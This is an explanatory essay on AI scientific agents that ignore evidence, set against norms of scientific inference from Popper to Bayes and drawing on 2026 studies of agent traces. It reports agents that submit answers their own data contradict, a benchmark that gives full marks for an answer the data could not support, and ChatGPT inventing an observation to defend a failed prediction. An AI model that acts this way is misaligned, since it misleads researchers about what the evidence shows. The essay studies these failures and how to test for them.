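# When AI scientific agents ignore evidence: the experiments, the norms of inference at stake and the tests that reveal it

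## What a scientific agent is and how a correct answer can fail to rest on the data

A scientific agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take measurements, run code, read the results and report a conclusion. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that go from reading the literature to running experiments, with feedback so that new evidence can inform the next research decision.

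Several 2026 studies found a weakness in that feedback. Agents often obtain a result and then reach a conclusion that isn't based on it, or keep a hypothesis after their own data have contradicted it. The conclusion may still be correct, because the language model learned a great deal of science in training. Whether such an answer counts as a finding depends on how the agent reached it.

### The agent loop

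In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version of a standard introductory chemistry exercise, identifying the metal ions in an unknown solution, for a study of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agent starts from a prompt that states the task and describes the tools, which let it add a reagent, heat the sample, centrifuge it, test it in a flame or measure its pH. The base model, which is the trained language model inside the agent, reads the prompt and writes a next step. If that step contains a tool call, the tool runs and returns an observation, such as the colour of a precipitate, which is added to the history of the run. The base model then reads the whole history and writes another step, and this repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a fixed limit on steps. The written record of the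 run is called the trace.

In the notation of Ríos-García and colleagues, the state at step $t$ is $s_t = (P, h_t)$, where $P$ is the task prompt and $h_t$ the history so far. The agent picks an action $a_t$ (a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer) according to a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The policy has two parts:

$$\pi_{\text{overall}} = f\big(\pi_{\text{LLM}},\ \pi_{\text{scaffold}}\big)$$

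The base model supplies $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$. It generates the text that determines which experiment to run, how to interpret the result and when to stop. The scaffold is the software around the base model that formats the prompts, passes on the tool calls and keeps the history. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* compares the scaffold to an Iron Man suit with a language model inside. In one common scaffold design, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model returns the name of a tool and its settings in a form that software can parse.

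Ríos-García and colleagues count the tools as part of the environment rather than the agent. This is useful because, if every agent has the same tools, an experimenter can swap the base model or the scaffold and see which of them changes the behaviour.

The base model's parameters stay fixed during a run of this kind, so whatever the agent learns from its experiments exists only as text in the history. The basic loop does not require the agent to compare a new result with its current hypothesis. The comparison happens if the base model writes it or if a scaffold requires it.

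### DENDRAL and inspectable inference

Earlier scientific software did force that comparison. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and records each fragment's mass and relative abundance. The chemist has to reason back from the fragments to the molecule. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), who built the program, recall in *DENDRAL* that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a problem on which to study how scientists form hypotheses, and that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested this one.

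Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) described the procedure in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*. A planning program checked the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms, then put groups that might be present on a list called Goodlist and groups that could not be present on another called Badlist. A generator then enumerated every chemically plausible structure compatible with those lists. A third program predicted each candidate's mass spectrum, rejected candidates whose predictions conflicted with the measured spectrum, and ranked the rest by how well they matched.

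A person could follow how DENDRAL reached its answers. The planning program kept its chemical rules in tables, so a chemist could change the theory by changing an entry, and a switch let the user see which major functions had run and what each had returned. DENDRAL also performed respectably in a small comparison with chemists. It solved a problem that a postdoctoral fellow got wrong, but missed another that the fellow had narrowed to two structures. It took two to five minutes per problem, while the chemists took fifteen to forty.

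Lindsay and colleagues stress that the DENDRAL project succeeded by taking on a small, well-defined problem and giving the program specific knowledge about it. Extracting that knowledge from a chemist was slow, partly because the theory of mass spectrometry was a patchwork of generalisations and exceptions. DENDRAL therefore relied on prior knowledge as heavily as any language model does. But its knowledge was stored separately from the data, and the program had to compare every candidate with the spectrum before accepting it as the answer.

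One task in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, finding the structure of an unknown compound from its spectra, is close to DENDRAL's own. In one trace the agent proposed an isopropyl ester. That structure should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms at a certain position in the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote down the discrepancy and submitted the ester anyway. By 1969 DENDRAL also had an NMR predictor, which it used to confirm and rank candidates, and it would presumably have ruled out the ester or ranked it lower because of a mismatch like this.

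### Where a correct answer can come from

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, describe a run on a dataset in a way that shows where the evidence enters. Each piece of code or tool call $u_i$ runs on the data $E$ and returns an output $o_i$:

$$o_i = \text{Exec}(u_i, E)$$

The calls and their outputs, in order, make up the record $\tau$ of the run. From that record and the task $x$, the agent produces its final answer $a$:

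$$a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$$

The data $E$ appear only in the outputs $o_i$, so they cannot affect the answer if the agent never opens the relevant file or ignores its contents. The base model's parameters $\theta$ can affect the answer independently of $E$, because they carry the model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

An agent can derive a correct answer from the data, which is what a benchmark built on a dataset is supposed to test. It can also remember the answer. On a multiple-choice question, it can rule out the other options and choose the one left, even if nothing in the data supports it. It can also guess, which works a quarter of the time on a question with four options.

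Zhang and Li give an example in which the agent could not have derived the answer from the data. They asked it which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a single-cell dataset (a record of gene activity measured cell by cell). The benchmark's answer was PECAM1, which they had deleted from the data. The agent wrote that the gene was missing from the dataset's gene list, then answered PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks. PECAM1 is a textbook marker for these cells, so the agent could have reached the answer from memory or by elimination, and we can't tell which from this run alone.

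A scientific agent can legitimately use prior knowledge, as chemists and biologists constantly do, and the measure that Zhang and Li propose does not penalize it. They require only that the answer still respond to changes in the supplied evidence.

### Ignoring evidence and resisting belief revision

An agent ignores evidence when it obtains a result and never uses it to inform any hypothesis or judgment. Ríos-García and colleagues show a trace in which an agent retrieved a list of 20 isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The list included the correct molecule, but the agent guessed without consulting it. This differs from a missing experiment, where an agent states a hypothesis and designs no test of it, because the agent already had the useful result in its history.

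An agent resists belief revision when it keeps a hypothesis after new evidence contradicts it or after the support for it is gone. "Belief" here means a hypothesis that the agent states and acts on, and does not imply that the agent has an inner life. In another trace from the same study, which involved a simulation of atoms in motion, the agent had mistaken a directory for a file. When the simulation failed with a message about lost atoms, the agent blamed the heating rate, and it revised none of its six hypotheses over three errors.

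The two failures overlap. In the ester case, the agent registered the evidence, at least enough to write it down, but did not change its conclusion. Zhang and Li call this pattern "noticing without acting", and it also fits the PECAM1 run. A measurement can be redundant and a single odd reading can be noise, so we need norms of inference to judge when leaving a result unused or a hypothesis unchanged is a mistake.

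Ignoring evidence differs from fabrication, in which an agent reports something that no tool returned. The human annotators who worked with Ríos-García and colleagues labeled fabrication separately. An agent that ignores evidence may have a trace in which every recorded measurement is genuine. The two faults can also occur together, as in a video that Science News describes. The YouTuber FatherPhi asked ChatGPT what happens to a horizontal pen, held at both ends, when one hand lets go. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would swing down. He then showed it live video in which he let go and the pen stayed level. ChatGPT kept its prediction and invented an observation to support it, saying it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected".

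Lack of skill is harder to separate out. An agent that cannot compute the right statistic or read an NMR spectrum will also reach conclusions that the data do not support. The agent in the atom simulation began with a technical mistake, and a more competent one might have had nothing to revise. Zhang and Li edited datasets so that the evidence pointed to a different answer, and found that agents followed the new evidence much more often when the gene names were hidden. Hiding the names does not improve an agent's statistical skill, so at least some of the failures with visible names must have had another source, probably competition from prior knowledge.

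To deceive deliberately, an agent would have to represent the correct conclusion and try to make someone believe a different one. The two failures are defined without reference to intent. In the PECAM1 and ester runs, the agents wrote the awkward fact in the trace, where any reader could find it, which suggests they were not trying to hide it. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced its answer, but deception is not needed to explain anything in these runs.

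### What scientific agents do at the end of 2026

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, agents help to run a yeast laboratory. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, started from a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast. They used a logic program to find rules in the database and a regression to link those rules to measured amino acid levels, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. Language-model agents designed experiments to test some of these, and laboratory robots ran the experiments. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the senior researcher Ross King says that human scientists remain essential for setting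 priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

Brunnsåker and colleagues list nine hypotheses about how a nutrient changes yeast's resistance to some stress. Resistance moved in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in three, and the other three were inconclusive. One of the successful hypotheses, that a compound called aminoadipate partly rescues yeast from formic acid, came from data in an experiment whose own prediction had failed, so the evidence changed the course of the inquiry. The language model does not deserve all the credit, because explicit logic and statistics generated the hypotheses and analysed the measurements. The system also stores every query to the language model and every response, which restores some of DENDRAL's openness.

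The AI company Anthropic gives its agents more freedom. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that agents built on its model Claude found an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system has repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known method of gene editing, but its function is still unknown. More routine work is also common. Anthropic says researchers have used its workbench Claude Science for tasks including single-cell sequencing analysis, the kind of task in which the PECAM1 run went wrong.

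*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several of the systems' findings, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

### Why a right-looking conclusion is harder to catch

People recheck an analysis when its conclusion disagrees with the answer key or a specialist finds it implausible, but a conclusion that matches expectations gives them no reason to look. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for scientific agents, which grade only the final answer, give the same score whether the agent looked the answer up or reached it by testing hypotheses.

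Reading the trace helps when the agent has written that it is overriding its data, as in the PECAM1 run. Zhang and Li give a short proof that a trace cannot show in general whether the answer depended on the data. For any run on the original data, one can construct two agents that produce exactly the same trace and answer, but when the evidence in the dataset is altered, one changes its answer and the other keeps it. A marker who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score. Whether the answer depended on the data is determined by what the agent would have done with other data, which a single run does not show.

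The difference is harmless to someone who only wants to know which gene marks endothelial cells, but it matters to a laboratory that wants to know what its own samples show, because the samples may be mislabelled, the tissue diseased or the textbook wrong. In those cases, an agent that answers from memory will be wrong but sound as confident as when it was right, and on a new question there is no answer key to check it against. Kevin Jablonka, one of the researchers behind the study of 25,000 runs, told Science News that in science one usually cannot trust a result without trusting the process that led to it.

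## What scientific inference requires, and when holding on to a belief is reasonable

An agent that leaves a result unused, or keeps a hypothesis after a contrary result, has made a mistake only if that result should have changed what it believed or did. Philosophers and statisticians have developed several standards for when a result should do so. They wrote with human scientists in mind, and some explained why a good scientist may keep a hypothesis that an experiment has contradicted.

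### Refutation and alternative hypotheses

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a contrary observation can refute a general hypothesis, but no number of observations can prove it, because the next one may contradict it. A scientist should therefore propose a conjecture that rules out some possible outcomes, and then look for those outcomes. We learn nothing about the world from a hypothesis that fits every outcome. Popper counted a theory as refuted only once researchers had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, so a stray reading is not enough reason to drop a theory.

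In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a routine. He advised scientists to write down several alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, get a clean result, and start again with the hypotheses that remain. One of his examples is benzene. If its bonds alternate, there should be five compounds with two of its hydrogen atoms replaced, and if the bonds are all equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three, which ruled out alternating bonds. Another is the table in first-year chemistry books for identifying an unknown sample, where the student adds a reagent, sees whether a precipitate forms, and picks the next reagent accordingly. Ríos-García and colleagues gave their agents a simulation of much the same exercise.

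Platt insisted on considering several hypotheses, an idea he took from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. Chamberlin had warned that a researcher with a single explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and starts pressing the facts to fit. Platt also offered a test that anyone can apply to a claim by asking what experiment could disprove it.

His article had a large following and many critics. Davis's *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* (2006) notes that it was severely criticized for its account of history and for idealizing certain fields. The method works only if the true explanation is on the list and the experiment rules out its rivals completely. Most results only make one hypothesis less likely than another, so a scientist also needs to know how much less likely it is.

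### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that either a hypothesis $H$ or its only rival $R$ is true, and that an experiment yields a result $E$. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The left side is the odds on $H$ after the result, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis.

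A researcher might give a hypothesis a probability of 0.90 and its only rival 0.10, so that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis. An experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.80 if the rival is. The likelihood ratio is 0.04/0.80, or 1/20, which cuts the odds to 0.45 to 1. The probability of the hypothesis falls to about 0.31, and the researcher should now favour the rival.

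A researcher who had better grounds for the hypothesis, and started at 0.99, can rightly go on believing it after seeing the same result. Odds of 99 to 1 fall to 4.95 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. But the chance of being wrong has risen from 1% to about 17%, and a second result of the same kind would lower the hypothesis's probability to about 0.20. The second result counts in full only if it is independent of the first, which would not be true of two readings from one broken instrument.

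Bayes' rule does not supply the starting probability, which matters a lot for a scientific agent. A base model may have excellent grounds for a textbook fact, but that fact is weaker grounds for a claim about a particular sample, which may not be a textbook case. An agent that carries the 0.99 over from the textbook fact to the sample will look as if it is reasoning from strong prior knowledge, but it is using the probability of a different claim.

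### Severe tests and total evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that science should ask how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, and should not try to assign the claim a probability. By the standard in her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In the worked example, the rival hypothesis would produce the contrary result 80% of the time. If the contrary result does not appear, the hypothesis has passed a moderately severe test. (A Bayesian would raise its probability from 0.90 to about 0.98.)

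Both schools hold that an agent's answer is not evidence if the agent would have given it whatever the data contained. Suppose the agent in the PECAM1 run would have named that gene for any dataset. Then its analysis had no chance of showing the claim to be false, so its severity was zero. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent's answer should not change anyone's belief about the dataset.

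Rudolf Carnap, in *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947), added the requirement of total evidence, which says that anyone judging how probable a hypothesis is must take into account all the relevant evidence they have. Suppose the researcher who started at 0.90 runs the experiment twice, independently, and gets one favourable result and one contrary result. Together, the results lower the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.68, whereas the favourable result alone would raise it to 0.98. Someone reading a report of only the favourable result would see nothing wrong with it.

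By the same requirement, ignoring a result is harmless if the result was equally probable under every remaining hypothesis, given what the agent already knew. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, one agent retrieved a list of isomers and never consulted it. This was not harmless, because the correct molecule was on the list.

### Blaming something other than the hypothesis

An experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. To predict a reading, a scientist has to combine the hypothesis with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works and the sample is pure. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all our beliefs about the world in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). If a hypothesis $H$ and auxiliary assumptions $A$ together imply an observation, and the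 observation fails to appear, then all that follows is

$$\neg(H\wedge A)$$

At least one of the two is false, and logic alone does not settle which.

Probability can help to settle it. Suppose the instrument in the worked example has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty one gives the contrary reading 80% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, a sound instrument never gives that reading, which might be how the 0.04 arises. A researcher who started at 0.99 and has now seen the contrary reading should think it 84% likely that the instrument was faulty, and so ought to inspect it. If the inspection finds nothing wrong, the researcher has to reject the hypothesis, because in this example only a fault could reconcile it with the reading.

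Physicists faced a real version of this in 2011. The OPERA experiment timed neutrinos travelling 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under a mountain in Italy. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* announced that the neutrinos appeared to move about 20 parts per million faster than light. The team put the odds of a statistical fluke at one in a billion, according to Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal neutrino result*. That figure covered only random scatter in the data, not the chance of a fault in the equipment.

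Physicists had strong reasons to expect a fault in the measurement. Relativity had survived many tests, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts per billion, although at much lower energies. The OPERA team had spent months looking for an error without finding one. It published the conflicting result, declined to draw conclusions about physics, and asked others to make independent measurements.

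In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of protons and got the same anomaly. This removed one possible source of error, but the detector's timing system had not changed. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing, then measured seven neutrinos, and their speed was consistent with that of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), revised after the fault was found, describes a badly connected optical cable that delayed a clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds and so made the flight look too short. The team dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and another detector. The timing jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. After correction for this and a smaller clock error, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds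 earlier than light would have, well within the measurement's uncertainty.

### Tenacity and its limits

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists always work with some discrepancies between theory and measurement. If each one counted as a refutation, no theory would last long enough for anyone to develop it. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of central claims, which its supporters protect from refutation, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. To limit this protection, he distinguished progressing programmes, whose adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, from degenerating ones, whose adjustments only explain away the last failure.

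In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet rather than rejecting Newton's theory. He calculated the planet's position, and astronomers found Neptune close to it. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched and never found it. Newton's theory stayed in place until Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit in 1915. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet where he predicted it would be.

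One of Galileo's opponents made a worse adjustment, which Chinn and Brewer (1993) describe in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*. After looking through the telescope, the opponent conceded that the moon had mountains, but claimed that a perfectly transparent crystal sphere surrounded them, so the moon was still a perfect sphere. He had noticed the conflict and explained it, but nobody could have checked his explanation.

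A scientist needs more than a strong prior to reasonably hold on to a belief against contrary evidence. The scientist has to notice and admit the conflict, explain why the result came out as it did, and put that explanation in a form that a further observation could test. The agent that proposed an isopropyl ester against its own NMR spectrum noticed and admitted the conflict but gave no reason to distrust the signal. The agent in the atom simulation did better at first, because it blamed the crash on the heating rate, a mistaken but testable explanation. It then failed to revise anything as the errors mounted.

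In *I Defy the Data!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, argues for a looser rule. He recalls a study in which prayer appeared to raise the success rate of in-vitro fertilization from 25% to 50%. He proposes that scientists should be able to say openly that they are keeping the theory and think the experiment is wrong, without inventing a flaw in it. They don't have to explain the result, but they must admit that it is incompatible with the theory and call for a replication, and they may not defy several experiments. These conditions fit the worked example, where a belief of 0.99 survives one contrary result but not two.

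### What scientists do with results that contradict them

Chinn and Brewer collected cases from the history of science, psychology experiments and classrooms, and sorted people's responses to anomalous data into seven kinds.

| Response | What the person does | A case from history |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Gives no explanation and changes nothing | Palaeontologists held a conference on mass extinctions without mentioning the iridium layer that Luis Alvarez had attributed to an impact |
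| Reject | Gives a reason to disbelieve the data | Astronomers blamed Galileo's first observations on flaws in the telescope |
| Exclude | Treats the data as outside the theory's scope | For decades, theorists in several fields could leave Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, to somebody else |
| Hold in abeyance | Expects the theory to explain the data some day | Newtonian astronomers waited for a solution to Mercury's orbit |
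| Reinterpret | Accepts the data and explains them by the old theory | Some scientists suggested that the iridium had seeped down from limestone above |
| Change the periphery | Adjusts a minor assumption | Galileo's opponent put the moon inside a crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | Gives up a core belief | Supporters of phlogiston went over to Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

Six of the seven responses leave the core of the theory in place. Chinn and Brewer thought in 1993 that the list was nearly complete. After testing it, they added an eighth response in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), which is being unsure whether the data are valid.

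The classification describes what people do without judging whether it is reasonable. Rejecting data can be right, as it was for OPERA, or lazy. Chinn and Brewer cite a study of undergraduates whose chemistry experiment gave correct results that contradicted their beliefs. Of these students, 45% said the data were wrong, and nearly half of that group could not name a specific error.

Historical cases are remembered because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to ordinary laboratory work. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology groups at an American university. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed twelve of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists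 first blamed a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

The scientists then ran follow-up experiments on 154 of the contrary results, and the anomaly recurred in 84. They explained 51 of these theoretically and 33 methodologically, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%. Interviews suggested that they were cautious at first because they knew how often methods go wrong. Woo and Walsh (2025), who spent two years observing two materials science laboratories, also found that failures in producing data were very common. When faults are that frequent, suspecting the method first is roughly in line with the calculation for the faulty instrument, provided that someone then checks.

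Dunbar's *How scientists think* reports a more favourable result from four meetings of one of the laboratories. Ten findings were both unexpected and inconsistent with the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of them led to new hypotheses. But the sample is small, Dunbar picked the laboratory because it had many surprises, and proposing a new hypothesis is less demanding than changing a theory. He also saw scientists ignore unexpected findings that came early in a project and affected only an auxiliary assumption. That need not be a mistake. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite an argument that Michael Faraday succeeded with a similar policy of trying to confirm early and disconfirm late.

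The scientists in these meetings also reasoned with colleagues. When one postdoctoral researcher drew eleven conclusions from his findings in a talk, colleagues limited, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of them. By contrast, people working alone in psychology experiments, such as Peter Wason's game of guessing the rule behind a number sequence, tend to test only cases that fit their guess.

None of this shows that scientists reach the right verdict. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers held that no crystal could produce. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for several years. He had found quasicrystals, whose atoms follow an ordered pattern that never repeats exactly, and he won the Nobel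 Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery.

### Whether the route to a conclusion matters

These norms all concern how a conclusion relates to evidence. Someone could object that if a conclusion is correct and an independent check confirms it, how the agent reached it doesn't matter.

Popper would have agreed with part of this. He considered the origin of a hypothesis a question for psychology and held that its standing depends only on the tests. On this view, an agent may take its hypothesis from memory, a database or a random number generator. The yeast hypotheses at Chalmers came from a logic program and a regression, but this did not count against them, because robots then tested them on yeast.

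The objection is strongest in mathematics. Bisht and colleagues, who argue that current agents are not ready for autonomous work in the natural sciences, exempt formal fields from their argument. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, either verifies the proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. Once the proof is verified, it makes no difference whether a person, a language model or blind search wrote it, because the proof contains its whole justification and the program has checked all of it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

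The opposing view has a long history in the theory of knowledge. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but no good reason for it. Alvin Goldman held in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, and reading a stopped clock is not a reliable process. Jablonka's remark about trusting the process applies this idea to agents.

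Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, go further. They want developers to build AI systems around the norms of science, a goal they call scientific alignment, and they name five such norms:

- traceability, a chain of inference from evidence to claim
- coherence with established knowledge, with any conflict flagged
- verifiability against nature
- calibration, meaning accurate statements of uncertainty
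- intelligibility to the scientists who use the output

A correct prediction from an opaque process does not meet the first norm. Their example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the folded shape of proteins. They consider it valuable, but they take the aim of science to be understanding, and AlphaFold does not show why proteins fold as they do. In their view, even an oracle that was always right would not be doing science.

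Thais and colleagues argue about what science is for in a position paper that reports no experiment. A reader who mainly wants correct answers can accept their account of AlphaFold and still be satisfied with the tool. A drug company that needs the shape of one protein, for example, may reasonably not care whether AlphaFold provides understanding. Traceability also has a more practical use, even for those who don't see understanding as the final aim, because external checks outside mathematics are seldom as good as a proof assistant.

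In the search for new battery materials that Bisht and colleagues describe, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and returns only a proxy for a material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone has to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence. A failed synthesis may mean that the material is unstable or that the procedure was wrong, which is Duhem's problem again. Such checks are themselves scientific inferences, so they can go wrong in all the ways described above.

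When a user asks an agent what a dataset of cells or spectra shows, the agent's analysis may be the only test of its conclusion.

A good record on benchmarks does not justify the agent's belief either, although Goldman's view that reliable processes produce justified beliefs might seem to allow it. Reliability depends on the range of cases considered, and an agent that answers from memory is reliable only where the samples agree with the textbook.

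## Eight laboratory and simulation tasks: what 25,000 agent runs showed

Ríos-García and colleagues set out to measure how often agents follow norms such as Popper's cycle of conjecture and attempted refutation. They published the study in April 2026 together with Corral, the software that hosts the tasks and runs the agents. In the study's headline figures, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted and are easy to misread. The human experts' labels for the traces, and one or two of the traces themselves, better support the general complaint that agents neglect these norms.

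### The tasks, the models and the scores

The eight tasks fall into three groups. In hypothesis-driven inquiry, several answers are possible at the start and the agent has to gather evidence to choose between them. In workflow construction, the agent knows roughly what to do and has to carry out the procedure correctly. The third group, strategic reasoning, contains only one task, planning chemical syntheses. The table gives average scores with the ReAct scaffold. For tasks with more than one level, the scores run from the easiest level to the hardest.

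| Task | Group | What the agent has to do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure elucidation | Inquiry | Find a molecule's structure from its spectra | 42% to 39% | 2% at both levels |
| Ion identification | Inquiry | Find which metal ions a solution contains | 60% to 28% | 6% to 0% |
| Circuit inference | Inquiry | Work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring between pairs of points | 73% | 0% |
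| Retrosynthesis | Strategy | Plan a route to a molecule from ingredients on sale, within a budget | 85% to 38% | 75% to 18% |
| Atomic force microscopy | Workflow | Operate a real microscope that scans a surface with a fine tip | 100% to 0% | 60% to 0% |
| Molecular simulation | Workflow | Simulate moving atoms to predict a material's properties | 53% to 70% | 7% to 20% |
| Surface construction | Workflow | Build a computer model of a molecule on a catalyst | 100% | 87% |
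| Property prediction | Workflow | Train a machine-learning model to predict formation energies | 73% | 73% |

At the easiest level of the ion task, for example, the agent chooses among three to five common ions that react differently. At the hardest level there are fifteen or more candidates, some of which react alike, and the sample is too small for the agent to try everything. The circuit task needs almost no scientific knowledge, so it mainly tests logic and arithmetic.

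The third model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4o. Each model ran with both ReAct and structured tool calling, with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task. The researchers also tried tool descriptions of three lengths, but the length made almost no difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on most tasks. Agents came close to perfect scores when building a surface but not when running the microscope, so the researchers' conclusion that agents score almost perfectly on workflows holds only for the first. At the two hardest microscope levels, every combination of model and scaffold scored zero except one, which scored 40%. Each of those levels has only one task, so these scores come from a handful of attempts at two problems.

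### Turning a trace into a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 convert traces into graphs. (It was therefore annotating some of its own runs.) In a first pass, it labelled the steps in each message:

- a hypothesis is a revisable claim, such as "the most likely explanation is X"
- a test is any action that seeks scientific information
- evidence is whatever a tool returned
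- a judgment interprets a result and goes beyond repeating it
- a commitment is an answer that the agent has settled on without full support and will not revise

The annotator also marked final answers and neutral actions such as copying a file. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the labelled steps. An arrow could show that a hypothesis or judgment led to a test, that a test produced evidence, that evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaced another. The annotator had to back every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace.

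Software then searched the graphs for patterns. A trace has unused evidence if at least one piece of evidence has no arrow from it to a hypothesis, judgment or commitment. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no arrow to a test. A trace counts as one of fixed belief if no hypothesis ever replaces another.

This analysis covered far fewer than the study's 25,000 runs, most of which were not turned into graphs. The paper's appendix gives 626 annotated traces, while Science News reports 619. All of them came from runs that used the ReAct scaffold, because it makes the model write out its reasoning.

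| Share of traces with the pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis replaced | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The patterns were about as common at hard levels as at easy ones. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that agents apply the same habits whatever the problem demands, and carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically.

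Some of these numbers are inconsistent within the appendix. One paragraph gives the rate of revision after a refutation as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table it cites lists 41% and 21%. The same paragraph mentions two annotated models while the table has three, so it is probably left over from an earlier draft. The headline figures match the table.

### The run that rejected its own answer

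The isopropyl ester run is the clearest failure in the paper. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed a benzoic acid ester with an isopropyl group (a carbon atom bonded to one hydrogen and two methyl groups). It then used a tool to simulate the molecule's NMR spectrum, which put the six-hydrogen signal at 1.46 parts per million (the scale for NMR signal positions). The measured spectrum had a signal at almost the same position, 1.43, but it came from three hydrogens.

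The agent interpreted this correctly. It wrote that the sample contained a carbon with one methyl group, where an isopropyl group has two, and concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then made one more tool call, to compute a molecular formula, and submitted the isopropyl ester.

In its final message, the agent explained the mismatch by saying that "simulations are approximations and can have errors". An isopropyl group has six methyl hydrogens by definition. A simulation error could misplace their signal slightly, but it could not turn six hydrogens into three.

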